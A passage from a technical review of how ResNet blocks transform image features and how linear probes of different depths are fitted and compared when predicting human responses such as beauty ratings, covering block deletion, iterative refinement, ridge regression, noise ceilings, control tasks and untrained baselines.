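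Because $F_1$ is nonlinear, $F_1(x_0 + F_0(x_0))$ generally differs from $F_1(x_0) + F_1(F_0(x_0))$. The equation above therefore has only three terms, although it has four paths. For the same reason, the 65,536 paths do not correspond to 65,536 separate contributions to the output.

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) offer a third reading in *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*. They argue that the first block of a stage makes a rough estimate of a set of features and the remaining blocks refine it, so the level of abstraction changes only at the projection between stages. If they are right, a depth profile of ResNet-50 would contain four levels of abstraction, and probing all sixteen blocks would mostly show the estimate within each stage improving.

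### Deleting and reordering blocks

Veit and colleagues tested their account by removing the correction from one block at a time in trained networks, leaving the skip connection or projection in place. Their main network was a 110-layer pre-activation ResNet with 54 blocks, trained on CIFAR-10. For comparison, they trained a 15-layer plain VGG network. Deleting any layer of the VGG network reduced it to guessing. In the ResNet, removing the correction made a noticeable but modest difference only in the blocks that shrink the feature map. A 200-layer ResNet with 66 blocks, trained on ImageNet, behaved similarly, though the shrinking blocks mattered more there.

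When they deleted several blocks at random, the error rose smoothly. Deleting 10 of the 54 blocks left about one path in a thousand and raised the error to around 20%, about three times that of the intact network but far below the 90% expected from guessing. Deleting 20 blocks caused a severe drop in performance. The error also rose smoothly when they swapped random pairs of blocks with matching shapes, leaving out the shrinking blocks. Mild shuffling did little harm, even though it put some later blocks before earlier ones.

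The claim that the useful paths are short comes from a measurement of training. Veit and colleagues sent the error signal backwards through individual paths of the 54-block network and recorded how much reached the input. The signal shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the path. More than 95% of paths go through 19 to 35 blocks, but nearly all of the signal came through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of the total. When they trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at each step, its error was 5.96%, against 6.10% for normal training. Long paths therefore aren't needed for learning, but the trained network may still use them when it classifies an image, which is when a probe's features are computed.

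Which blocks are hard to remove depends on where the design allows the representation to change. In *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017) dropped blocks from four networks trained on CIFAR-10. Two of them, a 110-layer ResNet and a wider one with twelve blocks, had convolutional projections between stages, and no single deletion hurt them drastically. The other two had no such projections. One kept the same map size throughout its ten blocks, and the other had thirty blocks with average pooling between groups of ten. In these two networks, deleting one of the first few blocks, especially the very first, was catastrophic. The first blocks also made corrections up to twice as large as their input, while later corrections were relatively small. Some part of the network has to turn the first crude features into useful ones, and most blocks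 become dispensable when projections can do this.

A 110-layer network is also an easy test of whether a network can work without one of its blocks. In the original ResNet paper, He and colleagues compared networks of 20, 56 and 110 layers and found that individual layers change the signal less in the deeper ones. Removing one block of 54 should therefore do less harm than removing one of 16.

Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do ResNets Route?*, tested every combination of active and inactive blocks in two smaller ImageNet networks. ResNet-18 has eight blocks, giving 256 combinations, which they ran on 10,000 images. ResNet-34 has sixteen blocks, giving 65,536 combinations, which they ran on 1,000 images. If the full network were literally an ensemble, the average output of all these reduced networks should approximate its output. The average gave the same category as the full network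 for 0.6% of images in ResNet-18 and 2.5% in ResNet-34.

Yan and colleagues also calculated how much of the output depends on blocks acting together. For two blocks, the interaction is the score with both active, minus the score with each one alone, plus the score with neither. If a category scores 2 with neither block, 3 with the first, 4 with the second and 9 with both, the interaction is 9 − 3 − 4 + 2 = 4, so more than half of the seven-point gain requires both blocks. The same method extends to larger groups. The interactions, measured by squared size, peaked at groups of five blocks in ResNet-18 and ten in ResNet-34. They conclude that short paths don't imply simple contributions.

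The position of these peaks may not show that the intact network relies on groups of five or ten blocks, because random outputs would peak in similar places. An interaction among $k$ blocks adds and subtracts $2^k$ outputs, and a network with $n$ blocks has $\binom{n}{k}$ such groups. If the outputs of the reduced networks were unrelated random numbers, the total squared size at each $k$ would be proportional to $\binom{n}{k} 2^k$. For eight blocks, this peaks at groups of five and six, with 72% of the total in groups of four to six. Yan and colleagues measured 71.6% in those groups for the score of the predicted category. For sixteen blocks, the random peak is at eleven, close to the ten they found. The measured peaks could therefore mean only that outputs become erratic once many blocks are missing. The failed averages don't have this problem and are enough to rule out a literal ensemble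 in these two networks.

Residual blocks aren't fully interchangeable. *I Dropped a Neural Net* (2026) poses the problem of recovering the order of 48 shuffled residual blocks, made of linear layers, from their weights and 10,000 data points. The last step of its method uses prediction error to correct the order, which can work only if a wrong order changes the error.

### Refinement as a step down the loss

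On the refinement account, every block in a stage estimates the same features without bias. Let $a^k$ be a feature's value after block $k$ and $A$ the value it is converging on. If this is right, the average of $a^k - A$ over many images should be zero. Greff and colleagues checked this in ResNet-50 with 5,000 ImageNet validation images. In the first three stages, the average error was close to zero and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. In stage 4, the blocks underestimated the final values.

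This is a weak test, because unrelated random corrections with an average of zero would give the same result. The running total would show no bias, and it would get closer to its final value as fewer corrections remained. The pictures that activate a channel are more informative. Chu, Yang and Tadinada (2017), in *Visualizing Residual Networks*, followed individual channels through successive blocks. One channel in stage 1 of ResNet-50, which Greff and colleagues reproduce, responded most strongly to six shiny highlights and three light sources in its first block. In later blocks, eight of its nine strongest responses were to highlights. This looks like one feature becoming more selective, but it is a single hand-picked channel.

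Jastrzębski and colleagues give the idea a mathematical form. Let $\mathcal{L}(h)$ be the loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, when the features are $h$. A Taylor expansion approximates the loss after one more block from the loss before it:

$$\mathcal{L}(h_i + F_i(h_i)) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + F_i(h_i) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_i)}{\partial h_i}$$

The gradient $\partial \mathcal{L} / \partial h_i$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If the dot product is negative, the correction moves the features partly downhill and the loss falls. Adding up the blocks gives

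$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{j=i}^{L-1} F_j(h_j) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_j)}{\partial h_j}$$

Training lowers the left-hand side, so it favours blocks with negative dot products. Each block then acts roughly like a step of gradient descent, except that it changes the features of one image rather than the weights.

The argument depends on three conditions. The corrections must be small, because the approximation drops terms that grow with their square. Each block must add its correction to its input and do nothing else, as in the pre-activation design that Jastrzębski and colleagues used. The features must also keep their shape so that the same loss can apply before and after a block, which limits the expansion to blocks within one stage.

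In the experiments, the dot product between correction and gradient was negative for every block, and more strongly so for later ones. When the researchers attached the network's classifier after each block of the last stage, accuracy rose gradually. The gains came largely from borderline images, whose classification would change with a shift of less than 10% in probability. But the corrections were only loosely aligned with the direction opposite the gradient, which would give a cosine of −1. For the last block of the 110-layer network, the cosine was about −0.1. This is well beyond chance, since two random directions among that stage's 4,096 values would typically have a cosine of magnitude 0.016 or so, but it means that only about 1% of the correction's squared length lies along the gradient.

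The condition of small corrections is doubtful in the networks researchers usually probe. When Yan and colleagues shrank all the corrections in their trained networks by the same factor, ResNet-18 gave the same answer as before for 93.8% of images with corrections at 95% of normal size, 73.1% at 80%, and only 5.2% at 50%. Gibson and Reisinger (2026), in *Outputs Converge Faster than Hidden States in Trained Deep ResNets*, study networks of $L$ blocks that keep corrections small by multiplying each one by $1/L$, and whose features approach a smooth curve as $L$ grows. They prove that the outputs get close to their limit faster than the features do, because only a few directions of error in the features affect the output. The theorem doesn't cover standard ResNets, which have no factor of $1/L$ and use convolutions. But it illustrates a general risk for probing, which is that networks with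 nearly the same outputs can differ more in their features, and a probe can pick up differences that don't affect the classifier's output.

The loss in this argument is the image classification loss. A block that refines the features to reduce it may make them better or worse at predicting beauty ratings, or make no difference. Refinement is therefore no reason to expect predictions of human responses to improve steadily across the blocks of a stage.

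### Sharing weights between blocks

If the blocks of a stage repeat one operation, they should be able to share one set of weights. Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, pointed out that a ResNet with shared weights is exactly a recurrent network, one that applies the same operation to its own output again and again:

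$$h_t = h_{t-1} + K(h_{t-1})$$

A ResNet whose layers share weights is equivalent to a recurrent network in which each layer corresponds to a time step, and Liao and Poggio conjecture that areas of the visual cortex work in this way. On CIFAR-10, they trained one ResNet with a single feature-map size and another with three, each with and without weight sharing. Sharing weights reduced accuracy only slightly, provided that each time step kept its own normalisation statistics.

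Jastrzębski and colleagues had more trouble with a deeper network. They shared all blocks from the fifth onwards within each stage of a 110-layer ResNet. With everything shared, repeating the same operation made the activations explode, and the network did badly. Giving each step its own normalisation, and starting its scale at 0.1, solved most of the problem:

| Network | Parameters | Error on CIFAR-10 | Error on CIFAR-100 |
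|---|---|---|---|
| 38 layers, nothing shared | about 570,000 | 6.99% | 29.66% |
| 110 layers, later blocks shared | about 570,000 | 6.62% | 29.94% |
| 110 layers, nothing shared | about 1,740,000 | 6.13% | 27.54% |

Repeating blocks recovered somewhat less than half of the full network's advantage over the small one on CIFAR-10, and none of it on CIFAR-100. The harder task seems to need blocks that do different things, and ImageNet, which has ten times as many categories as CIFAR-100, may need them too.

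These networks were trained with shared weights, so they show that repetition can work but leave open whether an ordinary ResNet repeats itself. Jastrzębski and colleagues tested this more directly by taking the last block of an ordinary trained ResNet-110 and applying it 20 more times. They had to scale down its output to stop the activations from exploding. Accuracy on borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%, but only about 51 of the 10,000 test images were borderline, and loss on the whole test set got worse.

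The evidence fits a mixture of the three readings. Early blocks and stage boundaries change the representation a good deal, while later blocks within a long stage mostly adjust it. The clearest support for refinement comes from 54-block networks using tiny images, but ResNet-50 has only three blocks in its last stage, including the boundary block.

### Why a late peak does not date the computation

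Suppose a rating depends on how warm a picture's colours are. The first block of stage 3 adds warmth to a channel that already holds the amount of texture, and the sixth and last block subtracts the texture. If warmth and texture vary independently with equal variance, a probe of this channel explains half of the variance in warmth after the first block and all of it after the sixth. The profile peaks at the end of the stage, even though the network computed warmth five blocks earlier and the last block only removed the texture.

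A late peak can also occur when responses depend on a combination of features. If people's ratings depend on colour and on whether a face is present, the best depth will be the first one at which a linear probe can read both, even though colour may have been available since stage 1. In both cases, the peak marks the depth at which the whole set of useful features is easiest to read with a weighted sum, rather than the depth at which the network computed them.

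Plain networks can also carry earlier information forward, but a ResNet does so by default within a stage. Longon's results suggest that less information passes unchanged across stage boundaries, so this carryover should complicate comparisons most between blocks of the same stage. The problem remains between stages, because a block that overwrites its input still computes its output from that input and may keep the same information in another form.

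Splitting the probe's prediction into contributions from the stage's input and from each block's correction helps show where the predictive information was computed. If most of the prediction for stage 4 comes from the projected output of stage 3, the blocks of stage 4 are very unlikely to have computed that information. A large share from the last block is harder to interpret, because the block may have computed something new or only rewritten an earlier result.

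## Fitting a readout from features to human responses

Researchers usually have human responses to a few hundred or a few thousand images, and far more features than images. Their choices in fitting the probe can change each depth's score, and sometimes which depth scores best.

### From feature maps to a score

Conwell and colleagues used a typical method to predict beauty ratings. They ran the 900 OASIS photographs through each frozen network and recorded the output of every operation, counting a convolution and the nonlinearity after it as two operations. They flattened each operation's outputs into a matrix $F$ with one row per photograph ($n = 900$) and one column per feature ($D$ columns). Storing these features saves time when fitting requires repeated passes over them. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images per second through ResNet-50 but read about 6,000 per second from a hard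 drive.

The next step reduces the number of columns, which is 802,816 at the end of stage 1 of ResNet-50. Conwell and colleagues used sparse random projection, which computes $P = FR$. The matrix $R$ has $D$ rows and $p$ columns and consists mostly of zeros. Its other entries all have the same size and a random sign, so each new feature adds and subtracts a random selection of the old ones (about 896 of them at stage 1). Neither the photographs nor the ratings affect $R$. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, such a projection can keep the squared distance between every pair of images within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its original value if

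$$p \geq \frac{4 \ln n}{\varepsilon^2/2 - \varepsilon^3/3}$$

For 900 images and a 10% distortion, the formula gives 5,830 features. It does not depend on the original number of features, so 5,830 is enough at every stage. *Future Video Generation Better Aligns with the Human Visual Cortex than Observed Video* (Bang, Chung and Kim, 2026) used 6,004 features to predict brain responses to 1,102 short videos. The formula gives the same number of features for 1,102 items at 10% distortion.

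The main alternative is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions in which the images differ most. *Sparsity in an artificial neural network predicts beauty* describes a network whose first convolution produces 3,211,264 features per image. The study applied PCA to each layer and kept enough components to explain 80% of the variance, but a human response may depend on the other 20%. *Representation Biases* argues that networks represent some features more strongly than others for reasons such as how simple or common they are, so variance can be a poor guide to importance. Random projection doesn't favor high-variance directions, but it needs more columns.

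Researchers then standardise each column so that the penalty in the next step does not fall more heavily on features with small values. The means and standard deviations should come from the training images alone. Conwell and colleagues calculated them from all 900 photographs, but this can make little difference because each test leaves out only one.

The probe itself is usually a ridge regression. It chooses the weights $\beta$ that minimise the squared prediction error plus a penalty on large weights:

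$$\hat{\beta} = \arg\min_{\beta}\; \lVert y - P\beta \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert^2 = (P^\top P + \lambda I)^{-1} P^\top y$$

Here $y$ is the list of standardised ratings, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. With more features than images, the formula has a unique solution only if $\lambda$ is positive. The penalty multiplies the weight along each principal direction of the features by $d/(d + \lambda)$, where $d$ is the sum of the squared positions of the training images along that direction. If $\lambda$ is 10,000, a direction with $d = 90{,}000$ keeps 90% of its weight and one with $d = 1{,}000$ keeps 9%. Ridge regression therefore relies mostly on the directions in which images differ a lot.

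The best value of $\lambda$ depends on the data, and researchers should choose it without looking at the test images. Nested cross-validation does this by splitting the data at two levels. Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, predicted brain scans of three people who viewed 720 images. The analysis divided the images into eight groups and held out each group in turn. It split the remaining 630 images into five smaller groups, used these to compare 29 penalties from $10^{-6}$ to $10^8$, and refitted the probe to all 630 with the best penalty. The refitted probe then predicted the scans for the 90 held-out images.

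Leutenegger chose the penalty by squared error, although the final score was a correlation. The penalty mainly changes the scale of the predictions, which correlation ignores, so correlation is of little use for choosing a penalty. In simulations, choosing by correlation often gave the smallest available penalty, regardless of signal strength.

Conwell and colleagues chose the penalty more simply. They tried values from 0.1 to 1,000,000 on an AlexNet, an older network that they then left out of the main analysis, and used the best one (10,000) for every layer of every other network. To score a layer, they fitted the probe to 899 photographs, predicted the rating of the remaining one, and repeated this for all 900. The layer's score is the Pearson correlation $r(y, \hat{y})$ between the actual and predicted ratings.

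An uninformative probe can score below zero on this measure. Suppose a probe learns nothing and always predicts the mean of its training ratings. Leaving out a photograph with a high rating lowers that mean, so photographs with higher ratings get lower predictions. When one photograph is left out at a time, the correlation between predictions and ratings is exactly −1. The effect is weaker when larger groups are left out. In Leutenegger's eight-group scheme, predicting the training mean scored −0.092.

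### Allowing for noise in the human data

Even a perfect model could not match the mean ratings exactly, because a different group of raters would have produced slightly different means. Researchers estimate this noise by splitting the raters into two random halves and correlating the halves' mean ratings. Each half has only half the raters, so they adjust the correlation upwards with the Spearman–Brown formula, $r_{\text{split}} = 2r/(1 + r)$. Conwell and colleagues averaged this over 10,000 splits and then calculated the "explainable variance explained" as

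$$r^2_{\text{EVE}} = \frac{r^2(y, \hat{y})}{r^2_{\text{split}}}$$

For beauty in OASIS, the 72 object-recognition networks had a mean accuracy of 0.746, and the ratings had a reliability of 0.989. This gives $0.746^2 / 0.989^2 = 0.557 / 0.978 \approx 0.57$, so the correction adds only about one percentage point to the uncorrected 56%. The correction matters more for the other image set, which includes art, faces, landscapes and buildings. The networks were less accurate there (0.671), but the ratings were also less reliable (0.862), so the corrected score was higher, at 0.607.

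Squaring the reliability is open to question. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which predicts people's ratings of image authenticity, approximates the highest correlation a model can reach as

$$r_{\max} \approx \sqrt{r_{\text{human}} \cdot r_{\text{model}}}$$

where $r_{\text{human}}$ is the reliability of the ratings and $r_{\text{model}}$ is that of the model's predictions across training runs. With a human reliability of about 0.67, the ceilings ranged from about 0.74 to 0.78. For a model whose predictions never vary, $r_{\text{model}}$ is 1 and the highest possible $r^2$ is $r_{\text{human}}$ itself, without a square. On this reasoning, the denominator should be $r_{\text{split}}$. The beauty score for OASIS would barely change (0.56), but the one for the other image set would fall from about 0.61 to 0.52. A perfect model of those ratings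 would score 1.16 on the squared version, which is impossible for a share of variance.

The choice of formula affects comparisons between ratings or image sets, and between brain areas with different amounts of noise. It doesn't affect which depth is best for a given rating, because the denominator is the same at every depth.

### The first linear probes of ResNet-50

Alain and Bengio's probes predicted ResNet-50's own 1,000 categories from the addition in each of its sixteen blocks. The researchers averaged each channel over all positions, and at each depth trained a linear classifier

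$$f_k(h_k) = \text{softmax}(W h_k + b)$$

where softmax turns the 1,000 category scores into probabilities. The table shows how often each probe chose the wrong category for validation images.

| Stage | Features per probe | Error after each successive block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 94%, 89%, 88% |
| 2 | 512 | 87%, 82%, 79%, 76% |
| 3 | 1,024 | 77%, 69%, 67%, 62%, 57%, 51% |
| 4 | 2,048 | 41%, 39%, 31% |

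In the table, the error falls at every step except between stages 2 and 3, where it rises by one percentage point. The growing number of features appears to explain little of the improvement. Of the 63-point fall, 53 points occur between blocks of the same stage, where the number of features is constant. At the first two stage boundaries, the number of features doubles but the error hardly changes.

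It makes sense that accuracy on this task is highest at the end, because the network's own final layer is a linear classifier and training directly pushes the averages it takes as input to be linearly separable by category. The improvement before that point is a by-product. It fits the finding of Jastrzębski and colleagues that successive corrections tend to reduce the classification loss, but the training objective doesn't require the improvement to be steady, and Alain and Bengio were surprised by how regular it was.

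Human responses may not become easier to predict all the way through a network. In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) used a linear probe on each layer of a vision transformer trained to classify images. The probe predicted whether each small patch of a photograph contained a boundary that most human annotators had marked. Average precision, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0.34 for guessing, rose from 0.456 before the first layer to 0.833 at layer 5, then fell to 0.617 at layer 12, the last layer. When a human response does become easier to predict all the way to the last layer, the method alone doesn't explain the rise, which also depends on the response and the features.

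### Less information but better predictions

Alain and Bengio's probes had an error rate of 88% at the end of stage 1 and 31% at the end of stage 4. The later features cannot contain more information than the earlier ones, because of the data processing inequality, but they are easier for a limited model, such as a linear probe, to use.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this into a definition. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of models that a reader is able to use. The reader's remaining uncertainty about $Y$ after seeing $X$ is the lowest average error, in log probability, that any model in the set can reach:

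$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right]$$

The usable information is the amount by which seeing $X$ reduces that uncertainty:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

where $\varnothing$ means that the reader sees nothing. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible model, this is the ordinary mutual information of Shannon's theory, and processing can never increase it. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear predictions with normally distributed errors of fixed size, it equals the best possible $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) multiplied by the variance of $Y$. The accuracy of a linear probe is therefore an estimate of information that a linear reader can use.

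Processing can increase usable information. In Xu and colleagues' example, decryption makes an encrypted message readable without adding any information.

A ReLU can make human responses linearly predictable when they weren't at the previous layer. Suppose a feature $x$ is −1 for an edge that goes from dark to light, 1 for an edge that goes from light to dark and 0 for no edge, each equally often. People rate how strong the edge looks regardless of its direction, so $y = |x|$. A linear probe of $x$ explains none of the variance, because the rating is the same at both extremes. If the next layer computes $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, -x)$, their sum is $|x|$, and a linear probe predicts the ratings perfectly. If a later layer keeps only that sum, the direction of the edge is lost and the information about $x$ falls from 1.58 bits to 0.92, but the probe still predicts the ratings perfectly.

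*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) measured how much of each convolution's input a simple model can reconstruct from its output. It tested nine networks trained on ImageNet, including ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. For convolutions larger than 1×1, the share of input variance that a linear model could reconstruct fell from nearly all in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last layer of most networks, including both ResNets. This share also reflects only the information a linear model can use, not the total, since larger decoders recovered more. In a ResNet, the skip connection can preserve what a convolution loses.

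Xu and colleagues also prove that the error in estimating usable information shrinks as the number of examples grows and is larger for more flexible sets of models. With 900 photographs and 5,830 features, a probe may miss a linear relationship it would find with a million photographs. A depth can therefore score well partly because its features let the probe find good weights from few examples.

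### Unequal features and a shared penalty

Alain and Bengio had to deal with unequal numbers of features across layers when they probed Inception v3, another image network. They gave every probe 1,000 randomly chosen features, which was a quarter of the features at one depth and fewer than one in 400 at another. They said this gave some layers an unfair advantage and that they had found no simple, fair solution.

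The usual control is to project every depth to the same number of features. This equalizes the number of columns but leaves the number of effective dimensions unequal, because a projection that preserves distances also preserves redundancy. If nearly all the variance at one stage lies along 50 directions, nearly all of it will still lie along 50 directions after projection to 5,830 columns. Spiridonov and colleagues count the principal components needed to explain 98% of the variance in a layer's input, and researchers could report the same figure for the features at each reading point.

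A simple baseline is also useful, because more features do not always predict responses better. Leutenegger tried to predict activity in V1, the first cortical area to process vision, from the first block of a small trained network. The block's 32 channel averages reached a correlation of 0.064, while two numbers per image, for brightness and local contrast, reached 0.081. If a few basic image statistics predict a response as well as stage 1 does, there is little reason to attribute stage 1's accuracy to the network's learned features.

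The penalty can also favour some depths. Suppose each channel of ResNet-50 is averaged over positions and standardised across 900 photographs, and every stage is fitted with Conwell and colleagues' penalty of 10,000. At stage 1, the 256 features have an average sum of squares of 900 per direction, and a direction of that size keeps 8% of its weight. At stage 4, the 2,048 features span at most 899 directions, so the average is about 2,050 and a direction of that size keeps 17%. Shrinking all weights equally would not change the correlation, but ridge regression shrinks weak directions (those with small sums of squares) more than strong ones. An excessive penalty therefore lowers the correlation for responses that depend on weak directions, and the same penalty may be excessive at one stage and suitable at another.

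Conwell and colleagues limited this problem by projecting all large layers to 5,830 features. A more complete solution is to choose the penalty separately for each depth, using only the training data, as Leutenegger and Bang and colleagues do for each location in the brain. *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* reports that when a single model includes all depths, one shared penalty spreads the prediction over all layers and biases the estimated best depth towards the middle. Giving each layer its own penalty reduces the bias.

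### Few images and the choice of the best depth

The standard error of a correlation is roughly $(1 - r^2)/\sqrt{n}$. For a correlation of 0.746, this is about 0.015 with 900 images and 0.044 with 100, so a difference of 0.03 between two stages could easily be chance in the smaller study. But all the probes predict the same images, so their errors partly cancel out in the difference between depths. To account for this, researchers can resample the images many times, recalculate the difference between two depths each time, and report the range of differences. They should resample the held-out predictions rather than refit the probes to resampled images, because refitting could put copies of the same image in both the training and test data.

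Picking the highest score also inflates it, as in Odonnat and colleagues' search for the best reading point. If four depths are equally good and their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.044, the best of the four will score about 0.045 too high on average. Neighbouring layers usually have similar errors, which reduces the excess. Conwell and colleagues chose each network's best layer and scored it on the same photographs. With 900 photographs the inflation should be small, but it gives networks with many layers a slight advantage.

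The problem was more serious for Bang and colleagues, who read features from a video-generating network with 40 layers and 50 processing steps, which gave 2,000 possible reading points. They chose the layer, the step and the penalty using 1,000 training videos and calculated the reported scores from 102 others. They selected layer 11 at the first step. Because they did not use the test videos for selection, choosing among 2,000 candidates did not inflate the scores.

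The location of the peak can be unreliable even when a separate test set makes the score fair. *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* warns that small variations in accuracy can change which layer is best. Sanghavi's probes, for example, predicted each patch's distance from the camera as well as boundaries. Sanghavi places the peak for distance at layer 8, two to three layers after the peak for boundaries, and treats this delay as the study's central finding. But the average error for distance was 87.5 centimetres at both layer 5 and layer 8. Distance stays readable into later layers than boundaries do, but the evidence that it becomes readable later is weak.

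### Probes that learn the task themselves

A sufficiently flexible probe can compute the answer itself from almost any features that identify the image, so its accuracy would reflect the probe more than the network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to detect this in language models. Its probes predicted each word's part of speech from the features of the ELMo network. For the control task, each word in the vocabulary was assigned a random part of speech, fixed across all its occurrences. The features should not encode these random labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

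| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more flexible probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task and more than 21 points on the random one. The control also changed the comparison between depths. A linear probe was slightly more accurate at ELMo's first layer than at its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective at the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead may come from features that make the word easier to identify. Smaller hidden layers and stronger weight penalties could make probes more selective, but dropout, a popular method that randomly switches off features during training, did not do so consistently.

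Later work disputes what control tasks measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task gives each word only one label and so rewards pure memorisation, whereas a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the features came from a network with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the features as well as the probe, so subtracting it does not isolate the probe's contribution.

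Images need a different version because a photograph, unlike a word, usually occurs only once in a dataset. One could give every object category a random rating and test the probe on new photographs from the same categories. Late stages of a ResNet would probably do well, since they separate categories. That would suggest that a probe for beauty might also rely on category averages, such as a high rating for beaches and a low one for rubbish.

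Shuffling the ratings among the photographs is simpler and tests for leaks between training and test data. The probe can't learn anything about new images from shuffled ratings, so a score above the expected chance level points to a leak. Shuffling also shows what the chance level is. Leutenegger shuffled the pairing of features and images 50 times, and the 97.5th percentile of the resulting scores was between −0.062 and −0.037, depending on the network and the number of features. One participant's real scores ranged from −0.021 to 0.008, which was above chance even though it looks like complete failure.

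Keeping the probe linear is the most common safeguard, and it may not reduce accuracy much. Sanghavi compared linear probes, which had 769 parameters, to probes with a hidden layer and about 197,000 parameters. The larger probes did slightly worse at their best layers, with an average precision of 0.826 against 0.833 for boundaries and an error of 92 centimetres against 87.5 for distance.

### Untrained networks

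An untrained control network has the same layout as the trained one but keeps its random starting weights. For a ResNet-50, that means the same number of features at every stage, the same receptive fields and the same skip connections. If the control's depth profile has the same shape as the trained network's, learning is not needed to explain that shape.

Depth can have an effect even in an untrained network. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the error rate of Alain and Bengio's probes fell from 8% on the raw image to 2% on features from untrained layers, with the biggest improvement at the first ReLU. Beauty ratings seem to be different. Conwell and colleagues compared each of their 72 object-recognition networks with an untrained copy, and no untrained copy beat its trained version at predicting beauty or either of the other two ratings they tested.

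An untrained control is most useful at every depth, as in Sanghavi's study:

| Layer | Trained, average precision for boundaries | Untrained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.456 | 0.392 | 0.064 |
| 3 | 0.817 | 0.597 | 0.220 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.601 | 0.232 |
| 8 | 0.803 | 0.599 | 0.204 |
| 12 | 0.617 | 0.593 | 0.024 |

The untrained network improves over the first three layers and then stays level, so the later fall in the trained network must come from what it learned. By the last layer, training gives almost no advantage for finding boundaries. Without the untrained network for comparison, a score of 0.617 might have looked like evidence of substantial learning, since guessing would score only 0.34.

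"Untrained" can mean several things in a network with batch normalisation, such as a standard ResNet. Normalisation uses averages that the network collects while it processes training images, and an untrained network has not collected any. Leutenegger tested one untrained version with the default values and another that had first processed some images without changing its weights. For one participant, the two versions' V1 scores differed by only 0.002 under ridge regression, but by 0.047 under representational similarity analysis, which tests whether images that produce similar responses in the network also do so in the brain. The choice of method also reversed the main comparison, with the trained network ahead under ridge regression and the untrained one with default values ahead under the similarity analysis. A study should therefore state how it set the normalisation values, and average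 over several random starts.

Spiridonov and colleagues randomise one layer at a time and give it the same input it would receive in the trained network. This separates the effect of training that layer from the effect of training earlier layers, which a comparison with a fully untrained network cannot do. The same approach could be applied to a ResNet by randomising the blocks of stage 4 and leaving stages 1 to 3 trained. If a probe then predicted a human response as well as before, its accuracy would not depend on the learned weights of stage 4.

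## Comparing what different depths contribute

A depth profile gives one score per depth, showing only how well that depth predicts a response on its own. Suppose stages 3 and 4 of a ResNet each explain 45% of the variance in beauty ratings. A model that uses both stages will still explain about 45% if they hold the same useful features, but it could explain far more if they hold different ones. Equal scores also don't show whether the two stages' features are alike overall, because a probe uses only the part of them that helps it predict. Individual prediction, joint prediction and overall similarity each need their own method, and stages that match on one can differ on another.

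### Which depth predicts best

Researchers can test a difference between two depths image by image. For each image $i$, they subtract one probe's squared error from the other's:

$$d_i = (y_i - \hat{y}_i^{A})^2 - (y_i - \hat{y}_i^{B})^2$$

If the average of $d_i$ is clearly above zero, depth B predicts better. Suppose the ratings of 900 photographs are standardised, each probe's squared errors average about 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.7, and depth B's average is lower by 0.03. A photograph that is hard to predict from one depth is usually hard to predict from the other, so the two sets of errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is about 0.015, and the difference is twice its standard error. If the errors were unrelated, the standard error would be about 0.033, and the same difference would look like noise.

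A permutation test makes fewer assumptions about how the errors are distributed. It picks images at random, swaps the two probes' errors on those images, recalculates the average difference, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of repeats with a difference at least as large as the real one. This tests whether the result would hold for new images, but only for the same trained network. Testing a claim about ResNet-50s in general also requires several networks trained from different random starts.

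Comparing more depths creates more chances of a false positive. Four stages give 6 pairs to compare, and sixteen blocks give 120. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.0083 for four stages and 0.0004 for sixteen blocks. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) applied this correction in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, which tested whether a change such as "two to three" follows the same direction in a network's features for handwritten digits, fingers, dots and spheres. Four kinds of image gave 16 tests per network, so they required p-values below 0.0031.

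The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when neighbouring depths make similar errors, because their tests are strongly correlated. A permutation test can account for this by repeatedly shuffling all depths together and recording the largest difference between any two depths each time. An observed difference counts as significant if it exceeds 95% of these maxima. Researchers can also avoid most of the multiple-comparisons problem by choosing one comparison in advance, such as stage 3 against stage 4.

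### Relative depth

Relative depth is a layer's position divided by the number of layers. It lets researchers compare networks of different lengths, but the same value can refer to very different points in two networks. For instance, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 differ only in the number of blocks in stage 3, so the same relative depth can fall in different stages of the two networks.

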